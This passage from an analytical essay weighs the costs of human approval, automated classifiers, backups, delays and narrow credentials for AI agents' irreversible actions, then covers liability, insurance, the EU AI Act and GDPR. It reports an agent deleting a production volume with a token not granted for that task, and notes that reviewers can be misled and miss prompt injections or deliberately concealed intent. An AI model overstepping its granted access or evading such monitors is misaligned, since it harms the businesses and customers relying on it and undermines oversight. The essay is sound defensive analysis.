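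Auto-review also stopped 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, which plant instructions in material the agent reads. That figure covers three types of attack, and it falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but a company with an approval gate worries most about deletions, so it should test them separately.

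Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so some of the 0.9% it refused may have been correct refusals rather than false ones.

Both companies acknowledge limits to their automated reviewers. OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and the company doesn't consider it a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic calls its classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully before approving it, and advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

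### Reviewing what a command does

As the Prisma accident showed, the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on where it runs. A standard clean-up command may in one project delete only files that the software can regenerate, but in another delete the source code and its history.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer called Caper that combines review with undo. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, then runs the agent's command in the workspace without showing the agent the output. It then gives a model a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and which passwords the command read. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

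Caper's runs ended in harm 6.7% of the time on 682 tasks where a careless approach would cause harm, compared with at least 14.8% for the six existing systems tested. In a second test, it blocked only 1.0% of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones. Its median decision time was 3.2 seconds, and it cost about two cents per task, so two cents per action is probably a cautious assumption for the example company.

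Caper can undo only what happens inside its sandbox, so it cuts off outgoing network access. It would therefore be a better fit for a company whose agents edit code than for one whose agents send emails and make payments.

### What a person adds after the classifier

A company could have a person check everything the classifier allows. The trial with 1,053 testers gives some idea of how much this would help, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them, about 5%. Adding the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

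If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands. They refused six, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people too.

A classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions reduces the example company's expected loss from $25 to $4.25 per action. A human review costs $6.40, so adding even a perfect reviewer would cost more than the remaining expected loss.

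| Option | Cost per action | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Human, catching 39.4% | $6.40 | $15.15 | $21.55 |
| Classifier | $0.18 | $4.25 | $4.43 |
| Classifier, then a human catching 5% of the rest | $6.58 | $4.04 | $10.62 |
| Classifier, then a human catching 40% of the rest | $6.58 | $2.55 | $9.13 |

Human review starts to pay again when accidents are expensive enough. If m is the share of harmful actions that the classifier misses and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches, the second check pays when

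m × d × p × L > $6.40.

With m at 17% and p at 1 in 2,000, L has to exceed about $75,000 for a perfect reviewer, $188,000 for one who catches 40%, and $1.5 million for one who catches 5%.

These thresholds assume that the classifier misses expensive accidents as often as cheap ones and that reviewers still refuse 1% of harmless actions. They also assume that d doesn't change with the frequency of harmful requests, which is optimistic because people are bad at noticing rare things. After the classifier, only about one request in 11,800 would be harmful, so the example company's reviewers would see one every five months.

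The best argument for keeping a human reviewer is that they may have information the model lacks. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work may not have meant it to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly attributes possible misses to ambiguous user intent or the model's lack of context about the environment.

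The user knows what they meant, and answering "Did you want this to delete the shared copy?" takes much less vigilance than spotting a bad command among hundreds of good ones. The testers in the trial lacked that advantage because they weren't working on their own projects. So 5% may be much too low for people reviewing actions they requested themselves, though nobody has measured it.

An independent reviewer avoids the requester's conflict of interest but may not know what the requester meant. For the riskiest actions, the requester could explain their intention and someone else could make the decision.

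Human review can still pay for the example company's eight riskiest actions. The classifier reduces the expected loss from each action from $160 to $27.20, and a reviewer must catch 23.5% of the harmful actions it misses to break even. A reviewer who catches 40% of them saves the company about $36 a day after costs, while one who catches 5% loses it about $40 a day.

### Buying an undo

Review is meant to reduce the number of harmful actions, whereas a backup reduces the cost of each one. Suppose backups let the example company recover from any accident with one hour of downtime and eight hours of staff time. L falls from $50,000 to $2,000, and the expected loss falls from $25 to $1 per action. Over 80 actions, backups save up to $1,920 a day compared with no review, much more than most companies of this size would need to spend on them.

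The value of each safeguard depends on which others the company already has. With the classifier in place, the same backups would save only about $326 a day, because the classifier already prevents most of the accidents. With the backups in place, even a perfect human reviewer would cost the company $5.40 more per action than the review saved. Adding up the savings from each safeguard as if the company had none of the others would therefore overstate the total.

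The $1,920 is also a ceiling because it assumes that the company can undo all 80 actions. Most of them are emails, which backups can't recall. Backups that protect only the eight live database changes would reduce the expected loss on each from $160 to $6.40, saving about $1,229 a day. A review also costs $6.40, so a perfect reviewer would then only break even on these changes.

A backup also has to work when the company needs it. If 5% of restorations fail, and each failure brings back the full $50,000 loss, then L is

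0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $50,000 = $4,400,

more than twice the original estimate. A company should store its backups where the agent has no permission to delete them, unlike those at PocketOS, and practise restoring them.

### Delay, limits and narrow credentials

Delaying an action makes it reversible for a while. An agent can mark a storage volume for deletion, or put an email in an outbox, and continue working. The action takes effect later unless somebody cancels it.

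A delay is worthwhile when the chance that someone notices a mistake in time, multiplied by the expected loss, exceeds the cost of acting later. If holding an email for half an hour costs 50 cents and its expected loss is $10, the delay breaks even when somebody catches 5% of the bad emails. But a delay only helps if somebody looks before it ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the PocketOS deletion, so a 48-hour window would have been ample. A wrong figure in an email may go unnoticed until the customer replies, in which case holding the email for half an hour won't help.

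Staging applies the same idea to a whole task. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier system, YoloFS, in which the agent works on a staging copy of the files and a person reviews all the changes before they become permanent. The reviewer gets one request per task, as with plan approval, but sees the agent's actual changes instead of its plan.

Caps on payments and deletions reduce the largest losses. In the mix where 1% of accidents cost $3.2 million each, that 1% contributed $32,000 of the $50,000 average. If caps kept every accident below $100,000, their contribution would fall to $1,000, lowering L to $19,000 and the expected loss to $9.50 per action. That would save $1,240 a day and remove the risk of bankruptcy. The caps would occasionally block a legitimate payment, which a person could then approve.

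Narrow credentials offer stronger protection, because an agent can't delete a volume if its token doesn't allow it. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the model did and even if no one was reviewing it. Replacing a token might take an employee four hours, or $400 at the example company's rates. If the old token carries even a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $3.2 million loss, the change pays for itself in less than two months.

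The companies that build these agents use such controls alongside their automated reviewers. OpenAI (2026) runs Codex internally with lists of allowed and blocked network addresses, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators also set rules that users can't override. In Claude Code, a company can write deny rules for particular commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply in every mode, even when the user has turned off permission prompts.

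A fixed rule works best when the company can describe the forbidden action exactly. "Never delete a storage volume" is easy to enforce, but enforcing "Never send a customer a misleading email" requires judgement from a model or a person.

### Checking a sample afterwards

Some companies let agents act freely, then check a random sample of their work. The example company could check eight irreversible actions a day, or 10% of the total, for $40. The agents would never wait, and there would be no false refusals.

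If one action in 2,000 is harmful, the sample would include a harmful action about once every 250 days. In that time the company would have ten accidents, costing $500,000. Nine would be outside the sample, and the tenth would already have done its damage when the checker found it.

Checking a random sample of actions gives an estimate of p that includes unreported harm. Checking only suspicious-looking actions will uncover more mistakes but won't show how common mistakes are overall. Checkers will also miss some harm in the random sample, so if they recognise only 40% of the harmful actions, the company should divide the rate they find by 0.4.

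Sampling can also stop a mistake from being repeated. If the purchasing agent in Darapaneni and colleagues' example placed forty overpriced orders, a 10% sample would have a 98.5% chance of including at least one. If the company checked sampled orders promptly, it would find the problem after about ten orders on average. It couldn't recover what it had overpaid on those orders, but it could prevent further overpriced ones.

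### Utah's acne pilot

A company can start with human approval and replace it with sampling once it has enough evidence. Utah is doing this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. Adults complete a questionnaire and scan their face, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments.

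The pilot has three stages. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the reviews, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's patient numbers and minimum durations.

| Stage | Patients | Human review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | Four weeks |
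| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% each month, plus every reported side effect or disagreement | None given |

(ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last stage as a weekly sample, but the state's own page specifies a monthly one.)

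Moving to the next stage requires at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If a severe event occurs, the company has to report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. Under Baudin's similar rule for factories, a single defect brings back full inspection.

The samples are too small to rule out rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients has a serious event, the upper limit on the rate of such events is 3%, and for 500 patients it is 0.6%. The 95% agreement target doesn't measure harm directly, since two competent physicians might choose different creams. This level of checking is reasonable for mild acne but would be reckless for chemotherapy. Utah therefore bars the system from prescribing oral drugs or treating severe acne, children or pregnant women. The office's general rule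 is that "the harder that harm is to undo, the less willing we are" to test a use of AI.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that the stages can slow a company's progress. After about three months, Doctronic's system for renewing existing prescriptions was still in its first stage, with a clinician authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state later tightened the requirement for leaving that stage from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of medications. This prevents a good record on one kind of action from being treated as evidence about another.

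The example company could also use staged relaxation for a new kind of action, but the time it takes depends on L, the cost of a mistake. If a mistake would cost $2,000, the upper limit on the expected loss falls below the $6.40 cost of review after about 940 harmless actions in a row. If a mistake would cost $50,000, it takes more than 23,000. A company that wants to speed up the process has to reduce the cost of a mistake.

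### Choosing an option for each kind of action

The order of the steps matters, because each safeguard reduces the value of those that follow. For each kind of action, the company should:

1. Remove the permission if the agent doesn't need it.
2. Add an undo if it costs less than the loss it would save, then let the action run.
3. Delay the action if waiting is cheap and someone is likely to notice a mistake in time.
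4. Cap the size of whatever is left.
5. Send the remaining actions to an automated reviewer.
6. Add human approval only if the reviewer would prevent more loss than the review costs. With a classifier that misses 17% and a reviewer who catches 40% of the rest, the original expected loss has to be above about $94 per action.
7. Check a random sample of everything that runs without approval.

At the example company, the main safeguard for each kind of action might be:

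| Kind of action | Main safeguard | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting storage volumes, which its agents never need to do | No permission | A new token costs $400 once |
| Editing files in a repository | Existing undo | A bad edit costs about $10 to reverse |
| Changing the live database | Backups the agent can't reach | Expected loss falls from $160 to $6.40 |
| Deleting an old archive | Delay | Keeping it costs $20 a month |
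| Issuing small refunds | A $200 limit | Expected loss is 10 cents if one in 2,000 is wrong |
| Emailing customers | Automated reviewer | Expected loss falls from $10 to $1.70 |
| Paying $400,000 to a new supplier | Human approval after the automated reviewer | A 40% catch rate saves $13.60 for $6.40 |

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a simpler system. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and any high-risk or irreversible action needs a person's approval. The last rule is too broad for the example company, because having a person review all 80 irreversible actions would cost $512 a day, while the classifier leaves only $340 a day of expected loss to prevent.

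Some of Anthropic's customers divide the work similarly, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block recursive deletes outright. An engineer at the technology company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but manually checks each action that touches production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. That is stricter than the table, but it makes sense for messages sent in someone's own name, where a mistake may cost more than the estimated $10.

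The threshold for human approval depends heavily on the classifier's 17% miss rate, which comes from Anthropic's employees, not the example company's agents. The company can measure its own rate by running the classifier on the 72 seeded errors it wrote for its human reviewers, which would cost about $1.44.

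## Who bears the loss, and when the law requires a human

So far the example company has paid for every accident itself. In practice, an accident can cost customers more than it costs the company running the agent. The car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS spent a Saturday without booking records, and they probably had no say in how PocketOS supervised its agent.

### When customers pay

Suppose the example company's customers absorb the $36,000 cost of the outage and spend $4,000 re-creating records. The company then pays the remaining $10,000, a fifth of L, and its expected loss is $5 per unreviewed action. Review costs $6.40 per action, so the company saves money by dropping it, even if its reviewers catch every harmful action. But the company and its customers together have an expected loss of $25 per unreviewed action, so review benefits them as a group if reviewers catch more than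 25.6% of harmful actions.

If the company pays a share s of each loss, its own break-even catch rate is 25.6% divided by s. With reviewers who catch 39.4%, the gate is worth $276 a day to everyone combined, but the company's own result depends on its share:

| Company's share of the loss | Its expected loss per action | Its break-even catch rate | Its net result per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $25.00 | 25.6% | +$276 |
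| 65% | $16.25 | 39.4% | $0 |
| 50% | $12.50 | 51% | −$118 |
| 20% | $5.00 | 128% | −$354 |

A company that bears only part of the loss is more likely to keep cheap safeguards. An automated reviewer that costs 18 cents per action and stops 83% of the harm still saves the company $4.15 of its own $5 loss. The company would instead drop human review of the eight riskiest actions. A person who catches 40% of the harm remaining after automated review prevents $10.88 of loss per action, but the company would have borne only $2.18 of that.

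Bankruptcy also shifts losses onto others. If the company can lose at most $2 million, it can't pay the remaining $1.2 million of a $3.2 million accident, even if a court orders it to. In the mix where 1% of accidents are that expensive, the company's average loss per accident falls from $50,000 to $38,000, and its break-even catch rate rises to about 34%.

### Liability and contracts

Liability law can make the company count its customers' losses. American negligence law has a test that closely resembles the break-even formula. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The court held that the owner should have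 had someone aboard during working hours.

For the example company, the test compares the $6.40 cost of review with the loss that review prevents, allowing for the errors reviewers miss. Omitting review would be negligent if available reviewers catch 39.4% of harmful actions, which prevents $9.85 of loss per action, but not if they catch 13.6%, which prevents $3.40. A court would also ask about cheaper precautions, such as backups. It would count customers' losses too, so records showing that the company had counted only its own fifth of the loss might hurt its defense.

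Negligence law is an unreliable remedy for many agent accidents. American courts often reject negligence claims when one business causes another a purely financial loss, leaving the parties to rely on their contracts. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless, so courts would not need to estimate p and d, but strict liability usually applies only to particular activities and products.

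Companies have also tried to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. Since January 2026, a California statute has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

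*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers of agents have to consider. The directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, and covers lost data only if the owner didn't use it professionally, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS or the rental firms.

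A contract can shift the loss back to the company more directly. If the example company agrees to pay customers $750 per hour of downtime, a 30-hour outage costs it another $22,500. This raises its share of L from 20% to 65%, just enough for a gate with a 39.4% catch rate to break even.

Contracts with suppliers, however, often leave most of the loss with the customer, even when the supplier could have prevented it more cheaply. Software and hosting companies commonly cap what they owe a business customer, often at about a year's fees. As an example of cheaper prevention, Railway could give all its customers 48 hours to undo a deletion by changing its own system once, whereas without that change every customer would need its own gate.

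### What insurers will pay for

Insurance can weaken the incentive to review. Suppose an insurer covers $40,000 of each $50,000 accident and charges the same premium whatever precautions the company takes. The company is back to paying a fifth of the loss. A gate with a 39.4% catch rate would cost the company about $187,000 a year and save it only $58,000, but would save the insurer $230,000 in claims. A yearly premium discount of between $129,000 and $230,000 for using the gate would leave both better off.

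To offer that discount, the insurer needs to know that the gate works, which it can learn from a test with seeded errors but not from a log full of approvals. An insurer that compared the options would probably ask for tested backups and an automated reviewer first, since they prevent more loss per dollar than the gate does.

Insurers don't have much data for such pricing yet. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies because agents don't fit the usual definitions. Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data. An agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it, without any attacker or unauthorised login.

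The PocketOS deletion is close to that borderline. The token was valid, but Crane had created it for a different purpose and had not given it to the agent for this task. A claim could depend on whether the deletion counted as unauthorised access.

QBE told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents that result from AI. Most insurers were clarifying their policy wording rather than adding exclusions, but some were discussing exclusions for failures of a single model that hit many companies at once. Insurers were also discussing agents that work as designed but still make a costly decision, which some may not class as a cyber event. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for specific AI risks, such as a model that performs worse than promised.

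Exclusions have spread further in other kinds of insurance. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that they are increasingly common in general liability policies and in professional liability policies, which cover faulty services, and that most policyholders haven't checked whether theirs has one. An exclusion leaves the company to bear the loss, which gives it more reason to supervise its agents, but only if it knows about the exclusion and could pay for the accident.

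According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. This has an economic advantage over selling an automated reviewer alone, because Harbor would pay for some of the losses from bad actions its reviewer missed.

### A name on the decision

Approval also gives the organisation a named person to hold responsible. This can help customers who want an explanation and managers who want to know what went wrong, but it can also be unfair to that person.

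In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger that a human operator will take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame went to the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them. The light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open.

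The same pattern appeared in March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and its safety culture. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

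The example company's reviewers would be in a similar position. If they catch 39.4% of harmful actions, they still approve about nine a year, each costing $50,000 and each with somebody's name beside it. The company decided how many requests they read, how long they had and what the screen showed. (Customers would usually sue the company, since employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work, but the reviewer could still lose their job.)

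The company may also come to value having a reviewer's name on the approval more than the review itself. A gate with a 13.6% catch rate loses $240 a day, but a manager who expects it to deflect blame might consider that cheap.

The best reply to Elish is that accountability gives reviewers a reason to look. Without it they have little reason, because they get none of the money they save. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors from relying on an automated aid than people who weren't accountable for either.

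Reviewers still shouldn't be blamed for every miss, because accountability can't help them recognize that a string of characters refers to a live database. A fair arrangement would hold reviewers responsible for things they control, such as checking the target and confirming that a backup exists, and managers responsible for the workload, the display and the measured catch rate. Reviewers who expect punishment for any accident may also protect themselves by refusing too many harmless requests.

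### What the EU AI Act requires

Sometimes the law requires human oversight regardless of the break-even calculation. The EU's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment. Others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and critical infrastructure.

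These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For product-related systems, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents change often, so many may not stay exempt for long.

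The European Commission's *Article 14* text, which includes the 2026 amendments, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Fines for breaking either article can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

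Article 14 doesn't generally require approval before each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. For other systems, a stop button may be enough if the harm is slow or reversible. A stop button would not have prevented a nine-second deletion, so "effective" oversight of an irreversible action probably means prior approval, a reliable undo or a narrower permission.

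The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. The July regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine, but this creates no new duty for a company using agents.

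The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could matter more, though they are non-binding. If a provider markets a system for general use without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the system can count as high-risk, and a disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough to avoid this. A company that repurposes a general-purpose agent for a high-risk use can also take on the provider's duties. Adding human oversight doesn't remove the classification either, because the draft treats it as a condition of compliance for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains.

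These rules would mostly not cover the example company's database changes and customer emails, but they would probably cover screening job applicants if the company used the same agent for that.

### Automated decisions about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan is the standard example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

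Article 22 applies regardless of whether a decision can be reversed. It doesn't normally cover deleting a storage volume, however expensive the deletion is, because that isn't a decision about a person. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant may cost the company almost nothing, so a review would never be justified by the company's own costs, but the applicant could lose a career opportunity.

Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a decision even if a person clicks "approve". European data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

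The UK loosened its version of these rules in 2025, but they still depend on whether human involvement is meaningful. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, rules out rubber-stamping and requires a reviewer with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can override it.

The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions in recruitment, Keystone Law (2026) reports. Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates by hand. But managers with many applications often seemed to look only at the highest scorers and leave the rest to the software. This left lower-scoring candidates, who were the most likely to need a human review, with less chance of getting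 one.

EU law may still change. The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group, objected that the rewrite would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October and must now negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 applies until they agree.

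### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies algorithms and public policy, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that required or encouraged human oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably provide this oversight, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and often override its good advice. In Green's view, the policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge, who also takes the blame when something goes wrong.

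The measured catch rates support the first step, at least for approving agents' actions. Article 14's attention to automation bias does little to answer it, because awareness is a weak remedy. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* still missed most silent defects after being warned about relying on the automatic checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly criticizes governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do but rarely addressing whether they can do it at each decision. The second step is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have abandoned if they had no human to point to.

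There is still a good case for mandates. A company that bears only a small part of the harm has little reason to pay for oversight, and a rejected applicant, unlike a business customer, can't negotiate compensation in a contract. A mandate makes the company pay for at least some protection. If proper review is too expensive, the company may decide not to automate the decision, which could be the right result.

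People may also be better at hearing appeals than at approving routine requests. Someone who contests a decision tells the reviewer where to look and may supply facts the system never had. Appealed decisions are also probably wrong far more often than ordinary ones, so the reviewer isn't looking for a very rare error. This supports the GDPR's right to human intervention even where routine approval works badly. But an appeal comes too late to help with a deleted database.

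Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice, provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. For an approval gate, the obvious evidence is the share of realistic seeded errors that reviewers catch, along with how often they refuse actions they should approve. Article 14 sets no minimum for either. The technical standards meant to explain how to comply are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the duties to 2027 and 2028.
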